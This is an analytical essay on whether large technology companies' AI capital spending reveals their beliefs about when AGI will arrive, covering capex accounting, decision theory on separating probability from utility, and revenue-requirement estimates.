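# What Corporate AI Spending Reveals About Beliefs in AGI: Separating Expectations from Risk Attitudes and Constraints

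## What does it mean to read a company's beliefs from its spending?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Forecasts of its arrival vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports medians of about 2033 on the forecasting platform Metaculus and 2047 in a large survey of AI researchers, which define AGI differently. Some observers look for better evidence in the spending of large technology companies. These companies know the technology from the inside, are spending record sums on data centres and chips, and stand to lose much of that money if demand falls short. The observers conclude that the companies must expect AGI soon.

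Whether the conclusion follows depends on what the spending figures include and how much one can infer about a person's expectations from their choices.

### What the spending figures count

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and networks. In late October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and Microsoft together expected capex of $720–740 billion for the year, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Amazon planned about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The four companies spent $416 billion in 2025 and $251 billion in 2024, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, so the total has nearly tripled in two years. Oracle, the other large hyperscaler (a company that runs very large cloud data centres), expects to spend $90–95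 billion in its 2027 fiscal year, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*.

News reports often call all of the companies' capex AI spending, as Love and Soper (2026) did in *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth*. The companies do not publish the AI share, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, notes in the documentation for its capex series. Amazon's capex also includes equipment for its retail business, and its cloud division accounted for about $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that about two thirds of its quarterly capex went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, which its customers use for AI and for ordinary computing. It also attributed part of its spending to higher component prices, which can raise capex without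 adding computing power.

The companies measure capex differently. According to Epoch AI, Alphabet and Oracle report only the cash they pay for property and equipment. Microsoft adds new finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases on credit, while Meta adds the repayments on such leases. Capex excludes operating leases, which resemble ordinary rent.

Microsoft's guidance for 2026 shows how much it matters what counts as capex. In July the company extended the estimated life of its data centres from 15 years to 25. Under one of the tests in American accounting rules, a lease is a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's remaining life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so many future leases became operating leases and were no longer counted in capex. Guidance fell from $190 billion to $175 billion, Fortune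 (2026) reported, with no change in actual spending. In October it fell again, to $170 billion, because outside suppliers of computing capacity were running late, according to Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?*. Anyone using the guidance to gauge Microsoft's confidence in AI would have taken the $20 billion fall as a loss of confidence, but the company's finance chief and its head of investor relations did not describe it that way.

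Capex also omits promises to spend later. Fitzgerald reports that Alphabet ended September with $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capex for the year, and $152 billion of leases not yet begun and other obligations. Meta is putting up 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will pay rent on the buildings from 2028 and 2029. These commitments may be better evidence of a company's expectations than this year's cash spending, since they bind the company for longer. They are hard to add to capex, though, because much of what a company has promised to buy will appear as capex in a later year.

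### From a decision to a belief

Revealed preference is the practice of inferring what someone wants or believes from what they choose. Paul Samuelson founded the approach in 1938 to describe consumers. If a shopper can afford either of two baskets of goods and takes one, she has shown which she prefers. To infer a company's forecast from its investment, an observer instead assumes that the company wants profit and works back to what it believes. Similarly, someone who takes an umbrella out on a dry morning reveals something about how likely she thinks rain is, provided the observer knows how much she dislikes getting wet and how much she dislikes carrying an umbrella.

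For a company, the link between belief and choice is usually the net-present-value rule. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar can earn a return in the meantime. If investors require 10% a year, then $110 due in one year has a present value of $100, and so does $121 due in two years. To judge a project, the company forecasts the cash it will bring in each year, averages over the possible outcomes according to their probabilities, converts each average to present value and subtracts the cost:

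NPV = −C + E[X₁]/(1 + r) + E[X₂]/(1 + r)² + …

Here C is the cost, E[X₁] is the expected cash in year one, and r is the required return. The company should invest if the result is above zero. Its view of AGI affects the expected cash in each year, because the more likely it thinks AGI is, the more weight it gives to very high earnings from a data centre.

An invented example makes the step from choice to belief concrete. A data centre costs 100. It will be worth 400 if AGI arrives within its working life and 60 if AGI does not, both figures being present values of everything the building and its machines will earn. The company cares only about expected value. Write p for the probability it gives to AGI. It breaks even when

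400p + 60(1 − p) = 100, so 340p = 40, and p = 40/340 = 11.8%.

This is the break-even probability, above which the company builds and below which it keeps its money.

| Company's probability of AGI | Expected value | Net present value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77 | −23 | Does not build |
| 11.8% | 100 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 20% | 128 | +28 | Builds |
| 50% | 230 | +130 | Builds |
| 90% | 366 | +266 | Builds |

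An outsider who sees the company build the data centre can infer that it puts the probability of AGI within the data centre's working life at 11.8% or more. The outsider can't tell whether the board thinks the chance is one in five or is almost sure of AGI. The decision to build also doesn't show when the company expects AGI, because equipment and buildings have different working lives. Alphabet told investors in October, in a passage Fitzgerald quotes, that its servers and networking equipment generally last six years and its data centres between seven and 40. A belief that AGI may arrive in the 2040s could justify building the shell of a data centre today, but would not justify filling it with chips.

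We can learn more about a company's beliefs from how much it builds than from whether it builds at all. Suppose a second data centre also costs 100 and would also be worth 400 with AGI, but only 30 without it, because the first already serves most of the ordinary customers. Its break-even probability is 70/370, or 18.9%. A company that builds one and turns down the other must put the probability of AGI between 11.8% and 18.9%. The upper limit holds only if the company stopped by choice. If it stopped because it couldn't get more chips, as when Microsoft's suppliers ran late, its estimate could be anything above 11.8%.

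The lower limit holds only if the outsider knows all the other numbers. His figure for the data centre's value without AGI is an obvious one to doubt, because ordinary demand for computing is strong. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose 48% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to *Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026). If such customers would make the data centre worth 90 without AGI, instead of 60, the break-even probability drops to 10/310, or 3.2%. If the value without AGI is 100, a company certain that AGI will never come loses nothing by building.

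### Two published versions of the inference

In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), the venture investor David Cahn asked readers to imagine a "market-implied AGI probability" that is a function of total data-centre capex. He argued that only AGI could justify the investments then under discussion for the coming decade, which included talk of 100 or even 250 gigawatts of power for AI data centres. He contrasted the market-implied probability with a "science-implied" one, which researchers would reach from first principles. He thought the two were diverging, because spending was climbing while several leading figures in AI had grown more cautious about when AGI would arrive.

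Cahn gave no formula or number. The second data centre in the example suggests that the implied probability rises with total capex only if, in a world without AGI, each addition is worth less than the one before. Calculating the probability would require knowing how fast that value falls, which Cahn did not estimate. He cited annualised revenue of more than $12 billion for ChatGPT and more than $5 billion for Anthropic as signs that AI was already fulfilling some of its promise. As the market for AI without AGI grows, the value of each addition falls more slowly, and a given amount of spending implies a lower probability of AGI.

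Two points in Cahn's essay limit its support for the popular version of the argument. He named Oracle, Meta and the data-centre company CoreWeave as the ones betting on AGI, but exempted Microsoft and Amazon, which he saw as increasingly intent on selling existing AI. Those two account for $390 billion of the 2026 guidance, more than half of the four-company total. He also doubted that investors understood what they were paying for. If he was right, the "market-implied" probability is a break-even probability, the one that would make the spending sensible, rather than one that anyone believes. People can spend past a break-even point without having calculated it.

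The divergence he described has not lasted unchanged either. Sarma and colleagues found that by early 2026, expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates.

The paper treats investment more cautiously than Cahn does, though it starts from a stronger claim. It says that the investment behaviour of major technology firms "constitutes an implicit forecast" of AGI, and it gives that forecast weight because the firms have something to lose. For scale, it compares their investment with the AI boom of the 1980s, whose most ambitious single project, a knowledge base called Cyc, received roughly $500 million over a decade. It puts the firms' investment at more than $300 billion a year. That figure comes from plans announced early in 2025, and the firms have long since exceeded it.

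Sarma and colleagues give three reasons for caution. The companies that invest most are often the ones that make the boldest claims about timelines, so an analyst who treats the claims and the spending as separate evidence may be counting one opinion twice. A company may also spend because falling behind a rival that reached AGI first would be catastrophic, even if it thinks AGI is some way off. And a handful of very rich firms may invest heavily in data centres simply because they have few comparably attractive uses for their capital. Elsewhere in the review, Sarma and colleagues note that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast can act differently because they differ in values, constraints and tolerance for risk. That makes it hard to call investment a forecast unless one can first separate out these other influences.

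Their evidence has another weakness. To show that the investors have transformative AI in mind, they cite OpenAI's mission statement and a prediction by Anthropic, but neither company is among the four whose spending they add up. Amazon's chief executive defended his company's capex in October by forecasting cloud growth of more than 40% in each of the next two years. Fitzgerald, who tracks mentions of superintelligence, found none in Amazon's or Alphabet's third-quarter remarks. Executives may believe things they don't tell shareholders, but the reasons they gave in public were about customers.

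### What else the spending contains

The amount a company spends on AI depends on the probability it gives to AGI, what it expects to earn with and without AGI, and what its rivals are doing. It also depends on the price of risk, which is the extra return investors demand for funding something that may fail. Executives may be unable to settle on a single probability, which economists call ambiguity, and in that case no single probability can be inferred from the spending. Funding and the supply of chips, electricity and building sites also limit what a company can spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating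 cash. The others drew on reserves or raised funds, so the total now depends partly on how willing lenders and shareholders are to finance it.

Economists call this difficulty an identification problem. An unknown quantity is identified when the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. If we know only that two numbers add up to ten, neither number is identified, and measuring the total more precisely does not help. Likewise, if the four companies published every invoice for their capex, an outsider would know exactly how much they had spent but still not know why. The companies might think AGI is likely, they might think it is unlikely but would be very profitable, or they might expect cloud customers to want more servers next year.

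An analyst therefore needs more than the spending to infer a belief. One option is to assume values for the missing quantities, either in a simple revenue target or in a full model of investment, and solve for the probability. The result is only as good as the assumptions. Another is to look for a different kind of observation that bears on just one of the missing quantities. Without either, the data support only a range of probabilities. In the invented example, that range starts at zero if the data centre might be worth 100 without AGI.

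## Why can one investment decision not separate probability from value?

The example of the invented data centre assumed, without saying so, that a dollar of profit was worth the same to the company whether or not AGI arrived. If a dollar is worth more in a world with AGI, the company will build at a lower probability of AGI, and if it is worth less, the company will require a higher one. An outsider who sees only the decision to build therefore can't tell a company that thinks AGI is likely from one that thinks it unlikely but places a high value on the profits it would bring, and observing more of the company's choices does not help.

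### The algebra

Utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome. In expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, a decision-maker multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose an investment leaves a company with x if AGI arrives and y if it does not. Write p for the company's probability of AGI, and u_A and u_N for the utility it gets from money in the worlds with and without AGI. The investment's expected utility is

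V = p·u_A(x) + (1 − p)·u_N(y).

Now pick any other probability q between 0 and 1, and define two new utilities:

v_A(x) = (p/q)·u_A(x) and v_N(y) = [(1 − p)/(1 − q)]·u_N(y).

Multiply v_A by q and v_N by 1 − q, and the q's cancel:

q·v_A(x) + (1 − q)·v_N(y) = p·u_A(x) + (1 − p)·u_N(y) = V.

A company with belief q and the new utilities gives every investment the same total as a company with belief p and the old utilities, so the two companies always make the same choices.

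In the running example, the data centre gains 300 with AGI and loses 40 without it. A company that puts AGI at 20% and values all dollars equally values the data centre at 0.2 × 300 − 0.8 × 40 = 28. Suppose a second company puts AGI at 40% but values each dollar in that world half as much. It puts no AGI at 60% rather than 80%, so to match the first company exactly, it must value each dollar in that world a third more. It then values the data centre at 0.4 × 150 − 0.6 × 53.3, which is also 28. The two companies would value every other investment identically too, so their investments cannot reveal that one thinks AGI is twice as likely as the other does.

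*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the same result for any number of outcomes. Even a complete record of someone's preferences among bets does not determine her belief. According to *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015), we can firmly conclude from that record only that she gives a probability above zero to any event in which the payoff affects her choices.

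### How Ramsey and Savage recovered probabilities

Economists nevertheless often infer beliefs from choices, using methods that go back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926 and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti in 1937. Both treated a degree of belief as a betting price. If someone will pay up to 20 cents for a ticket worth a dollar should AGI arrive, her degree of belief in AGI is 20%. They showed that as long as her prices obey the rules of probability, nobody can combine her bets into a sure loss for her. *On rereading Savage* (2021) points out that this approach in effect measures utility in money. Ramsey also had a way to measure bets in units of personal value, but Baccelli argues that methods of that type either share the problem or cannot express it.

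The statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), derived both probability and utility from a person's ranking of acts, where an act is a list of what she gets in each possible state of the world. Suppose she can choose between a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2035 and one that pays $100 if a lottery wheel with 100 numbers stops on one of the first 20. If she prefers the AGI ticket, she apparently thinks AGI is more than 20% likely. If we then add winning numbers to the wheel until she no longer cares which ticket she holds, the share of numbers that win is her probability of AGI by 2035. In place of the wheel, Savage used a postulate that guarantees events can be divided finely enough to measure her probability in the same way. Another postulate requires that her ranking of events by likelihood stay the same whatever the prize, so that if she prefers the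 AGI ticket at $100, she also prefers it at $1.

In *Context-Dependent Utilities*, Gaifman and Liu (2015) note that the procedure needs only two prizes to derive the probabilities, provided that one is better than the other and that the person could receive either in any state.

But the inference works only if the prize is worth the same to her in every state. If $100 is worth three times as much to her in a world with AGI, she will prefer the AGI ticket to the 20-number wheel even if she thinks AGI is only 10% likely. Savage's postulates do not rule this out. According to Baccelli, they guarantee that a utility function that is the same in every state can fit her choices, but not that this is her actual utility function.

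### Mr Smith's wife

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised the objection in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which the economist Jacques Drèze published in 1987. In Baccelli's retelling, Aumann describes a Mr Smith whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. An observer wants to infer from Mr Smith's bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. But his life would be very different without her, and money might matter more or less to him.

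Savage conceded that the problem was serious, but Tsakas quotes him as "willing to live with it until something better comes along". He also proposed describing the prizes more fully, as "$50 and the operation has failed" instead of "$50". Mr Smith must then rank impossible acts, such as one that gives him "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when the operation has failed. Gaifman and Liu find the same problem in Savage's example of a cook with five good eggs and a sixth that may be rotten. The theory must include an act that produces a good six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten. For AGI, it would have to include an act that delivers the profits of an AGI economy in a world without AGI.

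Baccelli considers several ways Mr Smith might react to his wife's death, only some of which would let an observer notice that anything was wrong. Suppose he thinks the operation has an even chance of success, and that if she died he would become cautious and value money at its square root instead of its face value. With a $100 prize, he would rather bet on an event that has a 10% chance and can occur only if she lives (an expected utility of 10) than on her death (5). With a $9 prize, he would rather bet on her death (1.5 against 0.9). His apparent beliefs change with the size of the prize, so the observer can tell that the method has failed.

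The observer gets no such warning if Mr Smith would simply enjoy each dollar half as much after her death. His bets are then consistent, and they match those of a man who values all dollars equally and thinks she has a one in three chance of dying. If he would be so devastated that money meant nothing to him, he bets like someone who thinks her death is impossible. Similarly, a board that expected money to be worthless after AGI would invest like a board that thought AGI would never come.

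The error in the inferred probability can be very large. Tsakas imagines a wife who thinks her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering. She will pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, because she would much rather have money to spend with him if he recovers. An insurer who assumed that she valued dollars equally in both cases would conclude that she put his chance of recovery at 90%. But an error this large requires a dollar to be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, which is a lot even given that preference.

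Another difficulty is deciding which prize to treat as having the same worth with or without AGI. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that bets in two currencies can give two different probabilities for the same person if the exchange rate depends on the event. Computing power could serve as a second currency. Suppose a year's use of a chip is worth three times as many dollars with AGI as without it. Someone whose dollar bets imply a 20% chance of AGI would then make bets in chip-years that imply 43%. Each set of bets is consistent, and neither can show whether the dollar or the chip-year has constant worth.

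In 1988, Kadane and Robert Winkler examined why a dollar's worth might vary, in work later collected as Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*. An expert may have other stakes in the event she is betting on. If her utility rises in a straight line with money, her bets still give her true probability. If an extra dollar matters less to her the richer she is, her other stakes can distort the probability inferred from her bets under all three betting procedures they studied. Large technology companies have very big stakes of this sort. A company that feared AGI would ruin its search business might buy data centres as insurance, even if it thought AGI unlikely.

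### What would separate belief from value

Theorists have proposed several remedies, each of which needs observations that a capex figure does not contain.

The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking people for hypothetical preferences. Mr Smith would compare lotteries over outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded", with the probabilities stated for him. Because his answers don't depend on his own belief, an analyst can use them to work out what money is worth to him if the operation succeeds and if it fails. The analyst can then divide that worth out of his ordinary bets to find his belief. Similarly, a board could say whether it would prefer $10 billion of profit in a world with AGI or $20 billion in one without. Baccelli, who favours this approach, accepts that it goes beyond observed choice, since nobody can choose which world to be in. An analyst who can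 put such questions to a board could also ask directly for its probability of AGI.

Drèze looked instead at people who can influence the event. In *Moral expectation with moral hazard*, the decision-maker picks a bet and an unobserved strategy that may change what happens. An archer who will win $100 for missing the target may miss on purpose. An observer could in principle vary his payments for a hit and a miss until he no longer cares which happens, then use those payments to infer how much a dollar is worth to him in each case. How much the observer can infer depends on how far the archer can shift the odds. Drèze and Rustichini (2000) find in *State-dependent utility and decision theory* that identification may be full or only partial. Baccelli argued in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019) that a solution is possible even when the person has no influence on the event.

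The archer is a better model for technology companies than Mr Smith, because their data centres train AI systems and may bring AGI closer. But to separate probability from value, an outsider would have to see a company choose among many contracts that paid different amounts with and without AGI. The companies' influence adds a complication, because the probability that matters to a company is the chance of AGI if it builds data centres, which may be higher than the chance if it does not.

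Other proposals need a lot of data or money. Tsakas reviews methods by Karni and Jean-Yves Jaffray that approach the true belief only as the rewards grow without limit. Jay Lu's method uses how people's choices shift as they receive new information, which takes many observations. Some methods of measuring utility would not help either. *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs Through Betting Consistency* finds the outcome that a client treats as halfway between two others, and checks that bets on different events give the same answer. This check would not detect a tripling in the worth of every dollar in one world, because the halfway points would stay the same.

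Tsakas's own remedy adds a second event that the person has no reason to care about once she knows how the first turned out. Suppose the paralysed man enters a trial that gives him a drug or a placebo with equal chances, and his wife thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery from 10% to 30% (an invented figure). She then believes the chance that he had the placebo is 25% if he recovers and 56.25% if he does not. An experimenter can learn both numbers from her bets on which treatment he had, with one set paying only if he recovers and the other only if he does not. Within each set, a dollar is worth the same to her whichever treatment he had. The overall chance of the placebo is 50%, and the two numbers, weighted by the chances of recovery and non-recovery, average to 50% only if the overall chance of recovery is 20%. His chance of recovery on the placebo is therefore 0.25 × 0.20/0.50,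 or 10%, which is her original belief.

An experimenter could try the same method with executives. She might tell them that a forecast of AGI by 2035 came from either a panel of experts or a coin toss, then have them bet on which source it was. Some bets would pay only if AGI arrived by 2035, and others only if it did not. The method would work as long as the executives had some use for money in both cases. Data-centre investments do not include paired bets of this kind.

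Some theorists stop trying to separate probability from utility and work with their product, which is enough to predict choices. An analyst could use this product to forecast next year's capex, but not to find out when the companies expect AGI.

### What would a dollar be worth after AGI?

For a new warehouse, it is reasonable to assume that a dollar is worth the same whether the project succeeds or fails. AGI is different because it might change what money can buy and who gets to keep it. Let k be the worth to the company of an extra dollar in a world with AGI, compared with an extra dollar in a world without it. With a gain of 300 and a loss of 40, the first data centre breaks even when

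300k·p = 40(1 − p), so p = 40/(300k + 40).

For the second data centre, which is worth only 30 without AGI, the loss is 70 instead of 40.

| Worth of a dollar with AGI (k) | Break-even probability, first data centre | Break-even probability, second data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 28.6% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 11.8% | 18.9% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 7.2% |

As before, the two figures in each row bound the probability assigned by a company that chooses to build only the first. The three ranges do not overlap, so an observer can narrow the estimate by seeing how much the company builds only if they already know k.

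A dollar might be worth more after AGI if machines could do most work, because money could then buy labour on a scale that is impossible today. Owning a scarce asset, such as a large stock of chips, might also bring influence that never appears in the accounts. But if scarcity only lets the company charge more for computing, the extra revenue is already in the 400 that the data centre is worth with AGI, so k should stay the same to avoid counting that revenue twice.

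A dollar might instead be worth less. If AGI made most goods abundant, a company's owners might have little use for more money. A government might also tax or seize the wealth of AI companies, which would lower k if it took the same share of everything they own, or lower the 400 if it took only the data centres. In a catastrophe, k could fall to zero. If a board thinks AGI is equally likely to lead to a world where k is 3 and one where money is worthless, k averages 1.5 and the break-even probability is 8.2%.

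Little evidence favors any of these values over the others. A value of 1 is convenient, and David Cahn's proposal to infer an AGI probability from total capex needs a value for k, but none of the figures he cites supports one. For a company that acts purely for its shareholders, investors' prices for risk supply a similar weight, though those prices also reflect more than beliefs. Without better evidence, an analyst should state k alongside any probability inferred from spending, because raising k from 1/3 to 3 cuts the break-even probability by a factor of almost seven.

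### Whose belief is it?

So far we have assumed that the company, like Mr Smith, has one belief and one set of values. A real company has managers who propose an investment, a board that approves it and shareholders who own the result. They may disagree about AGI and about what a dollar would be worth after it.

Suppose two directors vote on the first data centre. One puts the probability of AGI at 30% but thinks a dollar would be worth a third as much with AGI as without it. The other puts the probability at 5% but thinks a dollar would be worth three times as much with AGI. Both vote to build. An outsider who assumed that k was 1 and saw all their votes would estimate the first director's probability at 12.5% and the second's at 13.6%. He might report that the directors nearly agreed on a probability of about 13%, although neither of them believes that figure.

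A company's choices may not reflect any single probability, such as an average of its directors' views, even if each director has one. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* proves that, except under very restrictive conditions, two people who each maximise expected utility cannot reach a compromise that also maximises expected utility and respects every preference they share. This holds even if an observer can identify what money is worth to each of them in each state.

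Managers' incentives also distort the decision. A chief executive who would get full credit for a success with AGI but only half the blame for a loss without it acts as though k were 2, and builds if the probability of AGI is at least 6.3%. The shareholders might have wanted a threshold of 11.8%. They never voted on the data centre, and many may hold the stock for its cloud business or because it is in an index. Where a founder controls the votes, the spending may more closely reflect one person's belief, but an outsider would still need to know how much that person values a dollar after AGI.

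## How much revenue must AI spending earn, and what adoption does that imply?

Most attempts to infer a belief in AGI from AI spending start with what a company's data centres must earn, rather than what the company values. The analyst works out the revenue needed to cover the cost of the equipment, then how widely customers would have to use AI to supply that revenue. If that level of use seems out of reach for today's AI, the analyst infers that the companies expect AGI. But the required level of use can change several-fold depending on the share of customers' gains that suppliers keep, which is poorly known.

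### Cahn's $600 billion question

In June 2024, a year before he proposed a market-implied probability of AGI, David Cahn published an often-repeated estimate of the revenue AI spending must earn. In Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question*, he took Nvidia's annualized revenue and doubled it twice to get $600 billion, which implies a starting figure of about $150 billion. The first doubling converts the price of the chips into the cost of a working data centre, because chips make up about half of that cost and energy, buildings and backup generators make up the rest. The second allows for the profit of the company using the chips, which must charge its customers $2 for every $1 it spends on computing to earn a 50% gross margin.

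Cahn then subtracted the AI revenue he thought large companies could earn. He assumed $10 billion a year each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, and $5 billion each for six other companies, which he considered generous. Even with a few more companies on the list, he found a gap of $500 billion.

Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). This is close to the 50% Cahn assumes in his second doubling. The share was 201% a year earlier, so his assumption has only recently become realistic for Anthropic.

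Cahn (2026), in *AI's $1.5T Question*, describes the $600 billion figure as the revenue that one year's capex must earn over the equipment's whole life. Readers have often mistaken it for an annual requirement, as Tom's Hardware did in *AI industry needs to earn $600 billion per year*. The annual and lifetime amounts are equal only if spending holds steady. If equipment lasts five years, each year's purchases must earn $120 billion a year, and with five years' purchases in use, the total is $600 billion a year. When spending is rising fast, as it has been since 2024, the older purchases are much smaller than the new ones, so the revenue needed this year is well below the lifetime figure for this year's purchases.

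Cahn's estimate rose to $840 billion in June 2025 and $1.5 trillion in July 2026. He also gets the $1.5 trillion by doubling hyperscalers' 2026 spending on data centres, which most forecasts put at roughly $750 billion. One doubling is enough because that spending already includes the buildings. He puts the lifetime requirement for everything bought since the launch of ChatGPT at about $3 trillion.

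### What the equipment must earn each year

Cahn's method does not explicitly include the return that investors require. Economists account for it through the user cost of capital, which is the required return plus depreciation. Suppose a rental firm buys a van for $40,000. The van loses 25% of its value in a year, and the firm's investors could have earned 15% elsewhere. The van must bring in $16,000 that year beyond the cost of fuel, insurance and wages.

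The same sum works for data centres. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle will have bought about $2.45 trillion of equipment and buildings between 2024 and 2027, on figures that follow Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026). Part of that is still only planned. By the end of the period, depreciation will have removed nearly $800 billion of the value, leaving about $1.67 trillion. At a 15% return and 25% depreciation,

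required gross profit = $1.67 trillion × (15% + 25%) ≈ $667 billion a year.

Gross profit here means revenue minus running costs such as electricity and staff, before subtracting depreciation. About $417 billion of it covers the value the equipment loses, and the other $250 billion is the investors' return.

By this standard Cahn's estimate looks low. At the same rates, $750 billion of new equipment must earn $300 billion in its first year, $225 billion in its second and so on, for a total of $1.2 trillion over its life. Cahn's $1.5 trillion of customer revenue would leave only $300 billion for running the data centres and for AI companies' other costs and profit.

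The 25% depreciation rate is an average across assets that lose value at very different rates. Microsoft put about three quarters of its latest quarterly capex into short-lived assets, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026). If the rest went into buildings that lose 5% of their value a year, a 25% average means that the equipment loses about 32% a year, or half its value in less than two years. Alphabet depreciates its servers much more slowly, over six years. Cahn gave a reason to expect fast depreciation. Nvidia's B100 chip was expected to deliver 2.5 times the performance of its predecessor for 25% more money, so anyone renting out the older chip would have to charge about half as much to match it. However, customers keep paying for old chips when chips are scarce.

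### How much of the savings do suppliers keep?

Comparing the required gross profit of $667 billion with US wages gives a sense of how much adoption it would take. US employers pay about $8.46 trillion a year, or 59% of all wages, for tasks that AI could help with. That estimate counts tasks that are within AI's present cognitive ability, need little physical effort and face no regulatory barrier. A different list of tasks would change every percentage below. The required gross profit is about 8% of the $8.46 trillion.

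However, customers will keep some of their savings. If the data-centre owners earn a third of the savings as gross profit, customers must save about $2 trillion a year, or 24% of the wages. If the owners earn a tenth, customers must save 79% of the wages.

| Yearly depreciation | Required return | Surviving stock | Required gross profit | Savings needed if owners keep a third | Savings needed if owners keep a tenth |
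|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | $1.67 trillion | $667 billion | 24% of wages | 79% of wages |
| 25% | 8% | $1.67 trillion | $551 billion | 20% | 65% |
| 15% | 15% | $2.1 trillion | $630 billion | 22% | 74% |
| 15% | 8% | $2.1 trillion | $483 billion | 17% | 57% |

A longer asset life reduces the yearly depreciation charge on each dollar of equipment, but it also leaves more equipment on which investors want a return. At a 15% return, cutting depreciation from 25% to 15% therefore reduces the required revenue by only $37 billion a year. By contrast, cutting the owners' share from a third to a tenth more than triples the savings that customers must make.

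Customers must save even more if the share describes what they pay in fees, rather than what the owners keep as profit, because fees must also cover running costs. If electricity, staff and other running costs take 30% of revenue, for example, the owners need revenue of $953 billion. Customers must then save 34% of the wages if fees are a third of the savings, and more than the total wages if fees are a tenth.

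Past innovators seem to have kept much less than a third. The economist William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), estimated that they captured about 2.2% of the total benefit of innovation in US business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. They captured about 7% at first, but competitors' imitation reduced that share by about 20% a year. Innovators did better in the 17 industrial innovations that Edwin Mansfield and colleagues studied (1977), with a median return of 25%, compared with 56% for society. At Nordhaus's initial 7%, the $667 billion would require savings of $9.5 trillion, more than all the wages in question.

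But Nordhaus's figure covers profit above the normal return on investment, while the $667 billion consists of depreciation and a required return. If a machine costs $40 a year to own and replaces $100 of labour a year, its owner in a fully competitive market can still charge $40, or 40% of the saving, and make no extra profit. Nordhaus's estimate is therefore a poor guide to whether data centres will cover their costs. It is better evidence about whether their owners will earn much more than that, which matters if the companies are spending in the hope of enormous profits from AGI.

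Revenue may not even cover costs. Cahn argued that computing sold by the hour is becoming a commodity. In an industry with high fixed costs and a low cost for each extra sale, competition tends to push prices down towards that lower cost, as it has among airlines. Investors in fibre-optic cable in the 1990s lost their money even though they were right about the growth of the internet.

Heavier use of AI does not reliably bring the companies that build models proportionately more revenue. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cites data from the cloud platform Vercel on tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. The number of tokens that customers bought from OpenAI through Vercel nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but their value at published prices rose only about 15%. Price competition among models could cut OpenAI's share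 of the savings without cutting Amazon's, because customers who switch to a free model still need chips to run it.

### Working back from the price of OpenAI and Anthropic

Peterson also runs the calculation from the other end. He takes what investors paid for shares in OpenAI in March 2026 and Anthropic in May, prices that valued the companies at $852 billion and $965 billion, and solves for the revenue that would make their future cash worth that much. In its simplest form, his equation is

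value = Σ Rₜmₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ + R₁₀m₁₀(1 + g)/[(r − g)(1 + r)¹⁰].

The sum covers ten years. Rₜ is revenue in year t, mₜ is the fraction of revenue left as cash after operating costs, taxes and investment, r is the discount rate, and g is the growth rate after year ten. The last term is the present value of all cash received after year ten. Revenue starts at an annual pace of $24 billion for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic and grows at a constant rate.

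In the reference case, r is 15%, g is 2%, and the cash margin rises steadily from −10% to 25%. OpenAI then needs $1.32 trillion of revenue in year ten and Anthropic needs $1.47 trillion, for a total of $2.79 trillion. OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by 49% a year for a decade, and Anthropic's by 41%.

| Assumptions | Joint revenue needed in year ten |
|---|---|
| Reference: 15% discount rate, margin reaching 25% | $2.79 trillion |
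| 15% discount rate, margin reaching 40% | $1.68 trillion |
| 10% discount rate, margin reaching 25% | $1.21 trillion |
| 10% discount rate, margin reaching 40% | $0.73 trillion |
| Reference, but cash after year ten counts for half | $4.56 trillion |

The revenue that the share prices seem to require varies more than sixfold across the rows, even though the prices are the same in every row. In the reference case, about three quarters of each company's value comes from cash that arrives after year ten, and nobody can predict with much confidence who will be selling AI then or at what margin.

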